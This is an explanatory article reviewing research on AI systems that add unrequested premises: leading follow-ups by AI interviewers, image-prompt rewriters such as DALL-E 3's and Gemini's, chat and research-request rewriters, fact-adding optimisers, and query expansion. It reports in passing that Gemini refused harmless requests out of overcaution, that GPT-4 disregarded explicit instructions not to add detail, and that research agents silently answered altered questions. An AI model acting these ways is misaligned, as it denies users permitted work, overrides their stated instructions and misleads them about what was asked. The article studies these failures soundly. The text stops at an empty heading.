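AI interviewers seem to follow a fixed questionnaire fairly well. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, covers three studies, including one in which an AI system administered a 123-question survey. None reported that the AI had invented questions or answer options, or asked questions out of order. A count of changes made by people coding the recordings would be stronger evidence.

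Open-ended interviews, where the AI writes its own follow-up questions, leave more room for added premises. For *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) built an AI interviewer with one component that rephrases scripted questions to reflect earlier answers and another that writes follow-ups. They randomly assigned university students to chat with either this system or a human interviewer, and analysed 41 interviews. Both kinds of interviewer had instructions to avoid leading questions.

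The students' answers were equally relevant in both groups, averaging 4.9 out of 5. But a leading question can easily get a relevant answer, and Guven and colleagues did not measure how often either kind of interviewer asked leading questions. Their picture of the chat interface includes an example. A participant says they were about 20 when they first thought about the green transition, and the interviewer then asks which specific event or experience at that age led them to do so, although the participant had not mentioned any event.

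Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, had two AI systems interview 70 workers about their use of AI and found "only minimal instances" of leading or suggestive questions in either. Five experts rated 20 transcripts on how well the interviewer had preserved the participant's authorship of their account. SparkMe, the system designed to pursue unexpected themes, scored 3.75 out of 5, and the other system scored 4.20. With so few transcripts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

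In a test conversation from the same paper, SparkMe interviewed another language model playing a lawyer. SparkMe proposed thinking of AI as a "stress test" for the lawyer's reasoning and asked how the lawyer intentionally designed conversations to get the most from it. The simulated lawyer replied that it used AI as "a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning". Unless the phrase had come up earlier, a researcher reading only the answer would think the idea was the lawyer's.

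Researchers are starting to find such questions automatically. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a simulated environment for testing AI interviewers, uses a language model to label each thing the interviewer says as leading or not. Its definition of "leading" includes questions that "embed an assumption", so the model could flag false presuppositions as well as obvious hints.

An AI interviewer could score well on such a test by asking few follow-up questions. The British interviewers suggested an answer in almost half of their follow-ups, so an interviewer that seldom follows up has fewer chances to lead people, but it also learns less from them. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), researchers coded 230 turns in which an AI interviewer asked a question and found that it rarely probed an earlier answer.

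## Image generators that silently rewrite prompts

Many image generators use a language model to expand short requests before passing them to the image model. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to "generate a banana". The image model received a paragraph calling for a ripe, unpeeled banana with a "smooth, glossy texture" on a white background. A picture of a banana needs a background, so the image model fills in such details if the rewriter leaves them open.

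A detail added to an image request can be wrong about what the user wants, or about a real scene that the picture should show. It usually can't be false in quite the way that mentioning a barn is false when a film shows no barn, because the requested picture doesn't exist yet. Researchers rarely know what a user had in mind, so wrong additions are hard to measure. One experiment avoided this problem by giving every user a picture to copy.

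### Copying a picture through a rewriter

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) report on a December 2023 experiment with 1,893 people. Each person tried to reproduce one of 15 target images, such as a masked woman holding a shopping basket, using ten written prompts. The image model kept no memory between attempts, so every prompt had to describe the whole picture. Participants earned $4, and the most successful fifth earned another $8, which gave them good reason to be exact.

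The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three systems. The first was DALL-E 2, an older model that used prompts as written. The second was DALL-E 3 with OpenAI's default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt first. The third was DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction for GPT-4 to leave the prompt unchanged. None of the participants knew that software might change their words.

The researchers scored the results with CLIP, a neural network that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar when the content is similar. They measured the cosine similarity between the target's embedding and each generated picture's embedding. Because the same prompt produces a different picture each time, they averaged the scores of ten pictures per prompt.

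When instructed not to rewrite prompts, DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 on this scale, a modest advantage of about a fifth of a standard deviation. With default rewriting, it still scored higher, but by only 0.0069. Rewriting therefore removed 58 percent of the advantage (1 − 0.0069/0.0164), with a 95 percent confidence interval of 40 to 76 percent.

People using DALL-E 3 with the hidden instruction wrote prompts 24 percent longer than those using DALL-E 2, apparently because they found that the newer model could use the extra description. When the researchers later ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, similarity rose by 0.0084. The change of model therefore accounted for about half of the 0.0164 gain, and the way people adapted their prompts accounted for the rest. With rewriting, the gain was slightly below 0.0084, so rewriting removed about as much similarity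 as people had added by adapting their prompts.

Jahani and colleagues looked through the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added extraneous details or subtly altered the meaning. They did not count these changes or test which kind made results worse, so the 58 percent measures the overall loss from rewriting, not how often GPT-4 added details or made errors. They saved the rewritten prompts, each of which has a target image. A researcher could count how often GPT-4 put the woman with the basket in a supermarket aisle, for example, and check whether the target shows one.

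OpenAI offered no way to switch off rewriting at the time, and GPT-4 changed 59 percent of the comparison group's prompts even though they came with the words "DO NOT add any detail". The instruction did reduce the changes. On a scale of text similarity where 100 is an exact match, the prompts that reached the image model averaged 77 with the instruction and 44 without it. The experiment therefore compared heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting, so the loss relative to no rewriting is probably larger than 58 percent.

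### Designing a logo

The later journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* adds an experiment from the summer of 2025, in which 1,857 people designed logos. One brief was for a family-owned brewery in Vermont, whose logo had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. The experiment used the same three systems, so it also tested rewriting.

Because there was no target to copy, they scored the logos by having a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, make almost 21 million comparisons between pairs, each time choosing the logo that better satisfied the brief. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then turned the wins and losses into a strength score for each logo. The table shows how far DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 in both experiments, but its two columns use different scales.

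| System | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, told not to rewrite | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| DALL-E 3, default rewriting | 0.0069 | 0.8337 |

Rewriting increased the gain on logos by 3.2 percent, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.6 percent to a gain of 12.1 percent, so the data are equally consistent with no effect. The paper's abstract says that rewriting "can modestly improve performance" when it suits the task, which is more than this result supports.

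An added detail is less likely to be wrong in this task than in the copying task. A copper kettle beside the hops contradicts nothing in the brewery's brief, but it would make a copied picture less like its target. The judge also compared each logo only with the brief, not with what the participant wanted. If someone had pictured a plain line drawing and GPT-4 added rich colours to the prompt, the judge didn't take that mismatch into account. The experiment gives some reassurance about the quality of rewritten logos, but it didn't measure whether people got the logos they had in mind.

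### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini app showed that it was producing racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

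He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in a particular historical setting. He also wrote that the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

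Raghavan did not say what the tuning consisted of. It could have been further training, standing instructions, words added to each prompt or some combination. Outsiders suggested that the system added words to prompts. Baum and Villasenor describe how an image generator might turn "a group of pedestrians" into "a diverse group of pedestrians" before drawing it, and they discuss Gemini's failure in that context.

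Their evidence comes from tests of DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt described a "diverse group of elegantly dressed people" in front of a mansion. When they asked for "rich people", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity. OpenAI's system was adding words about diversity to some requests, which makes the explanation plausible for Gemini, but Google's account does not confirm it.

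The pictures alone don't show whether the rewriter added an assumption, because the image model also adds its own. Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times. The rewritten prompts added details such as a tailored suit and an office with a view of the skyline, but didn't mention ethnicity, gender or age. All 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young. Without the rewritten prompts, a viewer might have blamed the rewriter for all of these stereotypes.

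Whatever the mechanism, Google made an assumption that was reasonable for most requests but wrong for some. If the mechanism was added text, the error rate would have depended heavily on what people asked for. Adding the word "diverse" suits a request for pedestrians in a large modern city, but it introduces a false premise into a request for German soldiers in 1943. A developer who tested mainly on everyday scenes would find few errors and could easily miss the failure on historical ones.

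### Measuring how far a prompt has drifted

Developers of image systems know that rewriters can add or change too much. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes an image generator with its own rewriter, says that many other rewriters add "redundant or hallucinated details". It also gives a good reason to keep rewriting, which is that users often leave out necessary information, such as the wording of a title they ask for. *Maestro* (2025) warns that when a user asks for something fantastical, the language model may treat the request as illogical and "fix" it. A system that revises a prompt repeatedly can also compound such changes.

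One way to limit drift is to measure how far the rewritten text has moved from the original. Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Sem-DPO*, define semantic drift as the cosine distance between the embeddings of the original prompt x and the rewritten prompt y:

d(x, y) = 1 − cos(e(x), e(y))

Here e is the embedding, and d is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. They use this distance while training a rewriter by direct preference optimisation (DPO). In ordinary DPO, the rewriter learns from pairs of rewritten prompts, one of which led to a picture with a higher preference score. It gradually becomes more likely to write prompts like the winners, even if a winner has strayed from the original request. Sem-DPO multiplies the influence of each pair by a weight that shrinks as the winner's distance from the original grows:

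W = exp(−αd)

With α set to 8, as in the main experiments, a winning prompt at a distance of 0.1 keeps about 45 percent of its influence, and one at 0.3 keeps about 9 percent. Prompts can be rewritten without making the pictures less faithful to the originals, at least as CLIP measures it. On one of three test sets, CLIP's score for how well the pictures matched the original prompts was 0.268 when those prompts were used unchanged, 0.255 when they were rewritten with ordinary DPO, and 0.273 with Sem-DPO.

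But the distance measures only how much the text has changed, and does not distinguish a new claim from a new phrasing. A long, accurate paraphrase may end up further from the original than a version with one wrong word added. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee against drift depends on cosine distance "accurately reflecting meaning". The guarantee also limits only the picture's distance from the original prompt, which can be no more than the rewritten prompt's distance plus the image model's own error. It does not limit how far the rewritten prompt can move.

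In *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025) use a rubric instead. A language model compares the user's prompt with the rewrite and looks for drift in style, entities, attributes, counts and relations. It marks drift when the rewrite contradicts something the user specified or, for most of these categories, drops it. Additions compatible with the user's prompt do not count as drift.

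The rubric does catch serious damage. On a set of 64 difficult prompts, an older rewriter called PAG removed or contradicted an entity 37.5 percent of the time. RATTPO, the system that Kim and colleagues built, had a drift rate of zero in all five categories, on this set and on another 64 simpler prompts. (With 64 prompts, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent.)

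However, RATTPO works largely by adding details to prompts. In each round after the first, a language model reviews which earlier rewrites scored well, identifies aspects of the picture that the user left unspecified, such as the lighting or the setting, and writes new versions that fill them in. In one of the paper's examples, "A car drives on a road" becomes a prompt for a classic cream-coloured car on a sunlit Mediterranean road, with olive trees, lavender fields, golden hills, distant villages and a clear blue sky.

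Under the rubric, this rewrite has no drift, since the car is still driving on a road. If the user wanted the picture for a leaflet about winter driving in Scotland, almost every added detail would be wrong, but the drift score would still be zero. The judge has no information about the leaflet, and its instructions are to ignore "possible unspecified intent". That makes its verdicts more consistent, but injected premises are by definition things the user did not specify.

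Results from the same paper suggest that such details matter to users, and that the right way to fill them in depends heavily on who is asking. Kim and colleagues also had RATTPO tailor prompts to individual people, using a model that predicts how likely a given person is to prefer a picture. The tailored prompts raised the predicted probability by 0.197 for that person but by only 0.021 on average for nine other people.

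Researchers who check prompts by hand can also leave additions out of their counts. Marklová and Delucchi Danhier (2025), in *Human asymmetries in AI art*, generated 2,000 pictures with DALL-E 3 to study where it places people and animals in a scene. They too told it not to alter their prompts, but it often did. For example, it changed "The doctor is examining the patient" to "The South Asian female doctor is examining the Middle Eastern male patient". They had planned to discard pictures made from altered prompts, but added ethnicities and genders were so common for some prompts that they kept those pictures and replaced only the 38 whose prompts had changed more. That was reasonable for a study of left and right, but 38 out of 2,000 would be very misleading as an addition rate because it leaves out the added ethnicities and genders.

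*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) tracked how often rewriting added the word "traditional" to prompts. The word appeared in 23.2 percent of the rewritten prompts behind pictures labelled "impractical" and in 4.7 percent of the others. Adding it could, for example, result in a picture of a runner in ceremonial dress. This is a correlation for a single word, but it links a specific addition to a specific fault in the pictures.

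In their work on video search, Ren and colleagues count every unsupported addition, including those that also change the task. By that standard, the olive trees, the doctor's ethnicity and the banana's white background would all count, though few users would mind the white background. Counting unsupported details is therefore only a first step for pictures. Finding out which details are wrong requires a target image or an answer from the user.

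### What users can see

Image services still rewrite prompts. According to OpenAI's current developer documentation, its main language model "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance" when it calls the image generation tool. The tool's listed options include size, quality and file format, but none turns this off. Nobody has repeated the copying experiment with these newer models, so the 58 percent loss may not apply to them.

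The software returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt". OpenAI's *Images*, the reference page for a separate way of requesting pictures, lists the same field as optional. In the documentation's example, the request is for a grey tabby cat hugging "an otter with an orange scarf". In the revised prompt, the otter is wearing the scarf, which is the likely meaning, but both animals are now also "cute and friendly" in a "warm, heartwarming style". Those additions might well be unwanted in an illustration for a sad story.

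The field goes to the developer's software, and app users see it only if the developer chooses to display it. In the copying experiment, OpenAI's system was already returning the rewritten prompts in December 2023, and the researchers stored them, but the participants never saw them. A participant whose picture came back with an unwanted detail could not tell whether it came from GPT-4's rewrite or from DALL-E 3. Even if an app displays the revised prompt with the finished picture, the user still has to spot the mistake and try again. Chat and research assistants also rewrite text requests, and a wrong assumption is often harder to notice in a fluent answer than in a picture.

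## Chat and research assistants that rewrite the user's request

A rewriter can add details to a vague chatbot prompt, much as DALL-E 3's rewriter filled in the banana's background. Researchers have an advantage with chatbots because users often complain when an answer misses the point, and those complaints in stored conversations show which prompts might have needed rewriting.

Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) used such complaints in a Microsoft study, *Conversational User-AI Intervention*. They took 4,927 conversations about software, technology, mathematics and writing from WildChat, a large collection of real chats between people and chatbots. From each conversation, they selected the prompt that came just before a message showing dissatisfaction. One such prompt read only "Ruleta Casino". They gave a rewriter model the prompt and the earlier conversation, and told it to improve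 the prompt without changing what the user wanted. A chatbot answered the new version, and GPT-4o judged whether this answer was better than the one the user had received.

When GPT-4o also served as both rewriter and chatbot, the new answer won 80 percent of comparisons and lost 19 percent. Some of the losses came from prompts beginning with words such as "modify:", where the rewriter carried out the request instead of rewriting it. Others came from prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safety rules.

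The 80 percent figure does not isolate the effect of rewriting. The old answers came from whichever chatbot people had been using, and the new ones came from GPT-4o. The choice of chatbot clearly mattered, since prompts rewritten by the small model Llama 3 8B won 36 percent of comparisons when the same model answered them and 59 percent when GPT-4o did. The study did not have GPT-4o answer the original prompts, which would have separated the two effects. All the old answers had also already disappointed someone, so a second attempt at the same prompt might often have won too.

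### Assumptions that the rewriter listed

Sarkar and colleagues instructed the rewriter to list the assumptions behind any information it added. The chatbot received the rewritten prompt and the conversation, but not this list, so it could not distinguish assumptions from what the user had written.

In rewrites that led to better answers, GPT-4o assumed that a programmer wanted a step-by-step guide and that a writer wanted a story continued in the same style and tone. In rewrites that led to worse answers, it assumed that a user had Excel 2016 and that a story should follow the percentage breakdown of a four-act structure. The Excel version is a fact the user could have supplied in a few words.

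Five of the researchers checked 100 conversations by hand, with at least two people judging each. They found possible assumptions in 74 conversations, and rated them "very" plausible in 65 percent of those, or about 48. But there was no clear link between how plausible an assumption was and whether the new answer won. (The paper's conclusion mentions plausible assumptions correlating with better responses, which contradicts this result.)

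A plausible addition can also be false. Excel 2016 is a reasonable guess about an office worker's software, but it is wrong for anyone with a different version. The original users were not available to check the additions, so the study gives a rough estimate of how often details were added to prompts that had already failed, but not of how often those details were false.

Even the count of 74 is hard to interpret. Under the instructions in the paper's appendix, annotators were to look for assumptions only if they thought the rewrite had changed the user's intent at least somewhat, but only 26 conversations had an average intent score low enough to indicate such a change. The count could still reach 74 if, in 48 of the other conversations, one annotator saw a change and another did not. It is perhaps more likely that the annotators looked for assumptions in every conversation, regardless of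 the instructions.

A rewriter guesses better when it has more context. GPT-4o's rewrites won 83 percent of the time in conversations with at least five turns and 78 percent in shorter ones. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the figures were 81 and 68 percent. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that early in a conversation, a model should ask a follow-up question instead of guessing.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, give a theoretical reason why context matters so much. They split the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, into two parts for each possible intent I:

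P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The first part describes how the model carries out a task once the intent is clear, and the second describes how likely each intent is given the conversation. A more capable model improves the first part, but it cannot recover information the user left out, so it falls back on what an average user would want. For instance, if a conversation fits two intents equally well, no rewriter can pick the right one more than half the time.

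Liu and colleagues therefore give their rewriter guidelines drawn from the user's history. Another model writes these guidelines by comparing failed conversations with successful prompts for the same tasks and inferring how the user communicates. One example guideline is that a user who has not explicitly approved the previous solution is not satisfied with it. This may be true of some people, but it would misrepresent anyone who was happy with the answer and moved on. Using a history can replace many small guesses with one general rule, and if that rule is wrong, the rewriter will repeat the error in every conversation where it applies.

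### Does the rewrite keep the user's intent?

In the Microsoft study, annotators compared each rewritten prompt with the original and scored it for intent preservation, from 1 (intent not kept) to 3 (exactly the same intent). The average score across annotators was 2.5 or 3 for 74 percent of rewrites, 2 for 21 percent, and lower for 5 percent.

Rewrites that kept the intent mostly improved a prompt's structure or made it more concise. Among software prompts, low scores for keeping the intent tended to occur when the rewriter tried to make the request more specific or spell out its goal, which usually means adding something. But most of the low scores came from writing prompts with explicit or inappropriate content, which the rewriter had made more acceptable.

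A high score does not rule out a false premise. A prompt asking for help with a spreadsheet formula "in Excel 2016" has the same goal as one that doesn't mention a version, and an annotator could reasonably give it a 3. The rubric Kim and colleagues used for image prompts has a similar gap.

People also disagree about what counts as the same meaning. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers compared claims with their rewrites, in which the changed words were highlighted. They judged that 74.5 to 84.5 percent of rewrites kept the meaning across three rewriting conditions. On the 26 or 27 rewrites per condition that two people judged, the two agreed 67 to 85 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09 to 0.29, partly because two people will often agree by chance when most answers are "yes".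 A difference of a few points between two rewriters' scores therefore means little unless many people did the scoring.

Few researchers measure how unfaithful rewrites affect the final answer. *Deep Interaction* (2026) describes a system in which users edit a model's reasoning and a rewriter turns their corrections into a new prompt. GPT-4o judged 87.2 percent of 617 rewrites faithful to the user's correction and flagged the other 79 as containing hallucinations. The model then corrected its answer in 89 percent of the faithful cases and still did so in 70 percent of the flagged ones. Hard questions may account for some of that difference, since they are difficult both to rewrite and to answer.

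### Instructions not to invent details

A wrong assumption wastes more time in ChatGPT's deep research feature, which can search for tens of minutes before it produces a report. OpenAI says the feature clarifies the request, rewrites it and then does the research. To clarify the request, an intermediate model such as GPT-4.1 asks the user about goals, preferences and limits, and the rewritten prompt includes the replies.

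Developers who use the research models directly have to build the first two steps themselves if they want them. OpenAI publishes sample instructions for this, which include the line "If the user has not provided a particular detail, do not invent one" under the heading "Avoid Unwarranted Assumptions." Under these instructions, the rewriter should instead note that the detail is missing and have the research model treat it as flexible. OpenAI's sample request is for research on surfboards. If the user hasn't mentioned a skill level, a rewriter that doesn't follow the instructions might add "I am a beginner".

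A rewriter can add a false claim even when it tries to leave a detail open. When an essential detail is missing, the rewriter is allowed to "default to no specific constraint", and it must also write in the first person. "I have no budget limit" would arguably satisfy both instructions, but the user never said it, and it is false for most people. "I have not said what my budget is" would be safer.

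Other parts of the same instructions encourage additions. The first guideline is headed "Maximize Specificity and Detail". Another is to prefer official brand sites and large shops such as Amazon over aggregator sites for product research. The research model will read this as the user's own preference, so although it may be good advice, it is closer to a leading question than to a false premise.

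OpenAI's guide does not report how often rewriters obey these instructions. GPT-4 often disobeyed a similar instruction in the picture-copying experiment. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test for text. It examines whether models keep the degree of certainty in a text when they rewrite it. In one example, a radiology report mentions lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the model's paraphrase gives it as the explanation. A prompt rewriter could similarly change a patient's statement that they may have the disease into a statement that they do.

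Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase scientific findings or rewrite them as newspaper copy. Another model judged whether the certainty had changed, and its judgments were closer to the average human judgment than a typical person's were. When the researchers added instructions to keep the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve the level of certainty, the share of paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent, and the share of news rewrites fell from 64.3 to 41.9 percent.

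The instructions prevented about a fifth of the changes in paraphrases and a third of those in news copy. In the remaining errors, models no longer overstated certainty much more often than they understated it. The experiment did not count invented details, which may be easier for a model to avoid than a small shift in tone. But it gives little reason to expect that one line in a prompt will stop a rewriter from making assumptions.

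Errors can also build up when a system rewrites text several times. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 percent of radiology sentences more certain when it paraphrased them once, and 40 percent after five rounds.

### What happens when nobody fills the gap

If the rewriter leaves a detail out, the research model may supply it anyway. To see what people tend to omit, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected 176 pairs of questions from three junior researchers. Each pair contained a first attempt and the version that finally got a satisfactory answer. The first attempt lacked a limit such as a period or place in 45 percent of pairs, a technical term in 37 percent, and a preference about the answer in 33 percent.

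Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three research agents. They scored every answer against what the complete question asked for. The table shows the results for one test, ResearchQA, when all the important details were missing. The last three columns show how the agents responded to the vague questions.

| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, vague question | Asked the user (%) | Stated an assumption (%) | Did neither (%) |
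|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |

Much of the fall in scores was inevitable because no agent could know what the researchers had deleted. More worryingly, the agents seldom indicated that something was missing. One complete question was about using the inhaled drug tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

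The vaguer questions did not significantly change how often the cited documents supported the agents' claims. A user who checked the references would have found them about as reliable as before, even though the report answered a different question.

Agents that stated an assumption did not score better. In three of the four kinds of vague question, their scores fell further than those of agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, which would explain the larger drops even if stating an assumption does no harm. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can see and correct it.

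Once a claim is in the input, a research agent can commit to it before checking. *DeepRewind* (2026) gave agents running on GPT-4o an injected claim along with early evidence for it. In only 43.8 percent of runs, a baseline agent waited for independent support from the web before adopting the claim. The early evidence made this a demanding test, but a claim that appears to come from the user may be even harder to resist.

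### Adding facts on purpose

*POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter that deliberately adds facts. The rewriter, whose name is short for Prompt Optimization as a Service, is for small models that run on phones and similar devices. These models have less knowledge than large ones and handle typing errors poorly. One component corrects mistakes and another rephrases unclear wording. A third, the Fact-Adder, writes up to three short facts related to the request, totaling at most 120 tokens (words or parts of words), and the system puts these facts before the request.

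To keep rewrites close to the original, POaaS calculates how far the wording has moved:

drift = 1 − (0.5S + 0.3J + 0.2T)

S is the similarity of the two texts as strings of characters. J is 0.6 times the overlap in three-character sequences plus 0.4 times the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words. T is the overlap in individual words, with common words such as "the" given a fifth of the weight of other words. Drift increases by up to 0.2 if the rewrite loses more than a fifth of the original's numbers, quotations, names and links.

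On clean prompts, the system rejects a corrected version if its drift exceeds 0.15. The limit for a rephrased version is 0.08, or 0.13 if the original was unclear. A general limit of 0.18 applies to any candidate. The final prompt can be at most 2.4 times as long as the original.

A false premise can pass these limits easily. Take the question "How long did the Titanic stay afloat after it hit the iceberg, and how many of its lifeboats were launched?" Suppose that the rewriter changes "the iceberg" to "the second iceberg", which presupposes that the ship hit two. The added word leaves S at 0.968, J at 0.896 and T at about 0.915, so the drift is:

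1 − (0.5 × 0.968 + 0.3 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.915) ≈ 0.06

This is below every limit, and the question is only 7 percent longer. But the system would reject the harmless paraphrase "After hitting the iceberg, how long did the Titanic float, and how many lifeboats did its crew launch?" because its drift is more than 0.25. The formula has the same weakness as the embedding distance that Mohamed and colleagues used for image prompts.

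The system cannot be using the drift limit to screen the Fact-Adder's output either. Putting "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." in front of "Tell me a bio of Marie Curie." gives a drift of nearly 0.4. If the general limit applied to the combined prompt, it would exclude even this short, correct fact, so the system presumably treats facts separately.

Shim and colleagues tested POaaS with two small Llama models on 500 questions from each of six benchmarks. With the smaller model, average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks rose from 63.7 to 66.0 percent. On three others, the share of answers that GPT-5 judged free of hallucination rose from 44.5 to 48.1 percent. The gains with the larger model were about 1.4 points on both measures. They also removed components one at a time, with these effects on the smaller model's accuracy, in percentage points compared with unchanged prompts:

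| Version | Clean prompts | Prompts with 10% of words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| All components | +2.3 | +7.0 |
| Without the Fact-Adder | +0.5 | +6.4 |
| Fact-Adder only | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| Error correction only | +0.2 | +5.8 |

Added facts therefore accounted for most of the gain on clean prompts, while correcting errors mattered more for damaged ones. These gains are averages, and Shim and colleagues did not count how many of the added facts were false or how often the model repeated a false one. A gain of two points could come from a few helpful facts and no harmful ones, or from many of both.

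The published settings also make the results on clean prompts puzzling. POaaS leaves a prompt alone if its quality score is above 0.75 and its typing-error score is below 0.20. The penalties for vagueness, poor fluency and lack of clarity can't lower the quality score to 0.75 by themselves, and a prompt without spelling mistakes has an error score of at most 0.18. With these settings, the system would skip every correctly spelled prompt, so it could not have improved any of them. The experiments may have used different thresholds.

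POaaS does have a defence that looks at meaning. After each component, a guard model checks the result and should reject a rephrased question that contains a new claim, such as the second iceberg. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested how well four other models perform this kind of check. He made one change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "often" with "always", and asked the models whether the passage kept its original meaning. One of the four, Gemma 4 31B, then reworded everything around the altered sentence, and Kaliutau asked all four the same question again.

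The models were much more likely to approve the same change when the rest of the passage had also been reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when only the planted words differed, and 60 of 77 when the rest was reworded too. One of its approvals included the phrase "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". A short checklist covering facts, qualifications, frequency and similar points cut DeepSeek's wrong approvals to 1 of 78, though Gemma still approved 19 of 80. The rewording often introduced other small changes of meaning, but those were further reasons to reject a passage.

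A checklist of this kind might help a guard catch the second iceberg, because the original question mentions only one. It would help less with the Fact-Adder, which is supposed to add information that isn't in the request. Comparing an added fact about Marie Curie with the user's request cannot show whether the fact is true, and POaaS has no search step, so its guard has to rely on what a small model learned in training.

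## Machine-written search queries and suggested questions

The Fact-Adder in POaaS writes facts for the answering model to read. Search systems also use language models to write text that the user never asked for, but mainly to find documents. Query expansion adds machine-written text to a search query so that it matches more documents, since people tend to type only a few words and the page they need may use different ones. A mistake in the added text matters only if it changes which documents come back or if the text itself reaches the answering model.

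### Searching with an invented passage

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, introduced a method called HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings. A language model first receives the user's question with an instruction such as "write a paragraph that answers the question". An encoder then converts the invented paragraph into an embedding, and the system looks for real documents whose embeddings are close to it. HyDE can also average several paragraphs with the question itself:

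v = [f(q) + f(d₁) + … + f(d_N)] / (N + 1)

Here q is the question, d₁ to d_N are the invented paragraphs, f is the encoder and v is the embedding used for the search. The search returns only real documents, so the answering model normally never sees the invented paragraphs.

Gao and colleagues expect the generated paragraphs to contain errors. They argue that an embedding is too small to hold every detail, so it keeps the general subject and loses the invented specifics. On the web search test TREC DL19, HyDE raised the ranking score from 44.5 to 61.3 with the same encoder. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the most relevant documents are at the top of the first ten results. HyDE averages the paragraphs' embeddings, which assumes that a question has only one meaning. If half the paragraphs are about Mercury the planet and half about mercury the metal, the average may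 not be close to good documents on either.

*Query2doc* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) applies the same idea to keyword search. It uses a model, prompted with four examples, to write a passage that answers the query. It then adds the passage to the query, repeating the query five times so that the much longer passage doesn't outweigh it. The search uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. On TREC DL19, adding the passage raised BM25's score from 51.2 to 66.2. The passage alone scored 48.7, so the gain depended on keeping the user's own words.

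One of their test queries is "who sings monk theme song". The model correctly wrote that the song is "It's a Jungle Out There" by Randy Newman, but wrongly added that the television show *Monk* had used it since its premiere in 2002. The show adopted it for the second season, in 2003. The false date probably did little harm, because the document that answers the question contains the title and the singer's name, which the user hadn't typed, and doesn't mention a date.

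### When the passage reaches the answering model

Some systems give the answering model an invented passage alongside the retrieved ones. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested what happens when the two kinds of passage disagree. It gave a model one generated passage and one retrieved from Wikipedia, using only questions that the model could answer correctly from just one of them.

On the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-4 answered correctly 91.3 percent of the time when the generated passage was the correct one, but only 17.7 percent of the time when the retrieved passage was. It therefore relied on false generated passages roughly 80 percent of the time. The generated passage was the correct one in 1,120 of GPT-4's 1,883 conflicts, so some preference for it was reasonable, but GPT-4's preference was much too strong.

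The models in that experiment, all from 2023, relied more on generated passages than on retrieved ones, even when the generated passages contradicted what the models had learned in training. This seems to be partly because generated passages resemble the question more closely and read as complete texts, whereas search systems often cut documents into pieces of about 100 words.

A search agent writes its own queries and reads the results, and it may also keep the guess behind a query in its context. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had ten agents answer questions about fictional worlds, each described in 19 to 29 short documents. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, which lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude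 Opus 5.

The wrong suggestion reduced the share of runs in which the two GPT models' searches found any evidence against it, by 55.5 and 41 percentage points. GLM-5 found such evidence as often as before, yet its accuracy still fell by 21 points. The user supplied the premise in this experiment, so the results show how far a false premise can steer a search, but not how often software adds one.

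### What the writing model already knows

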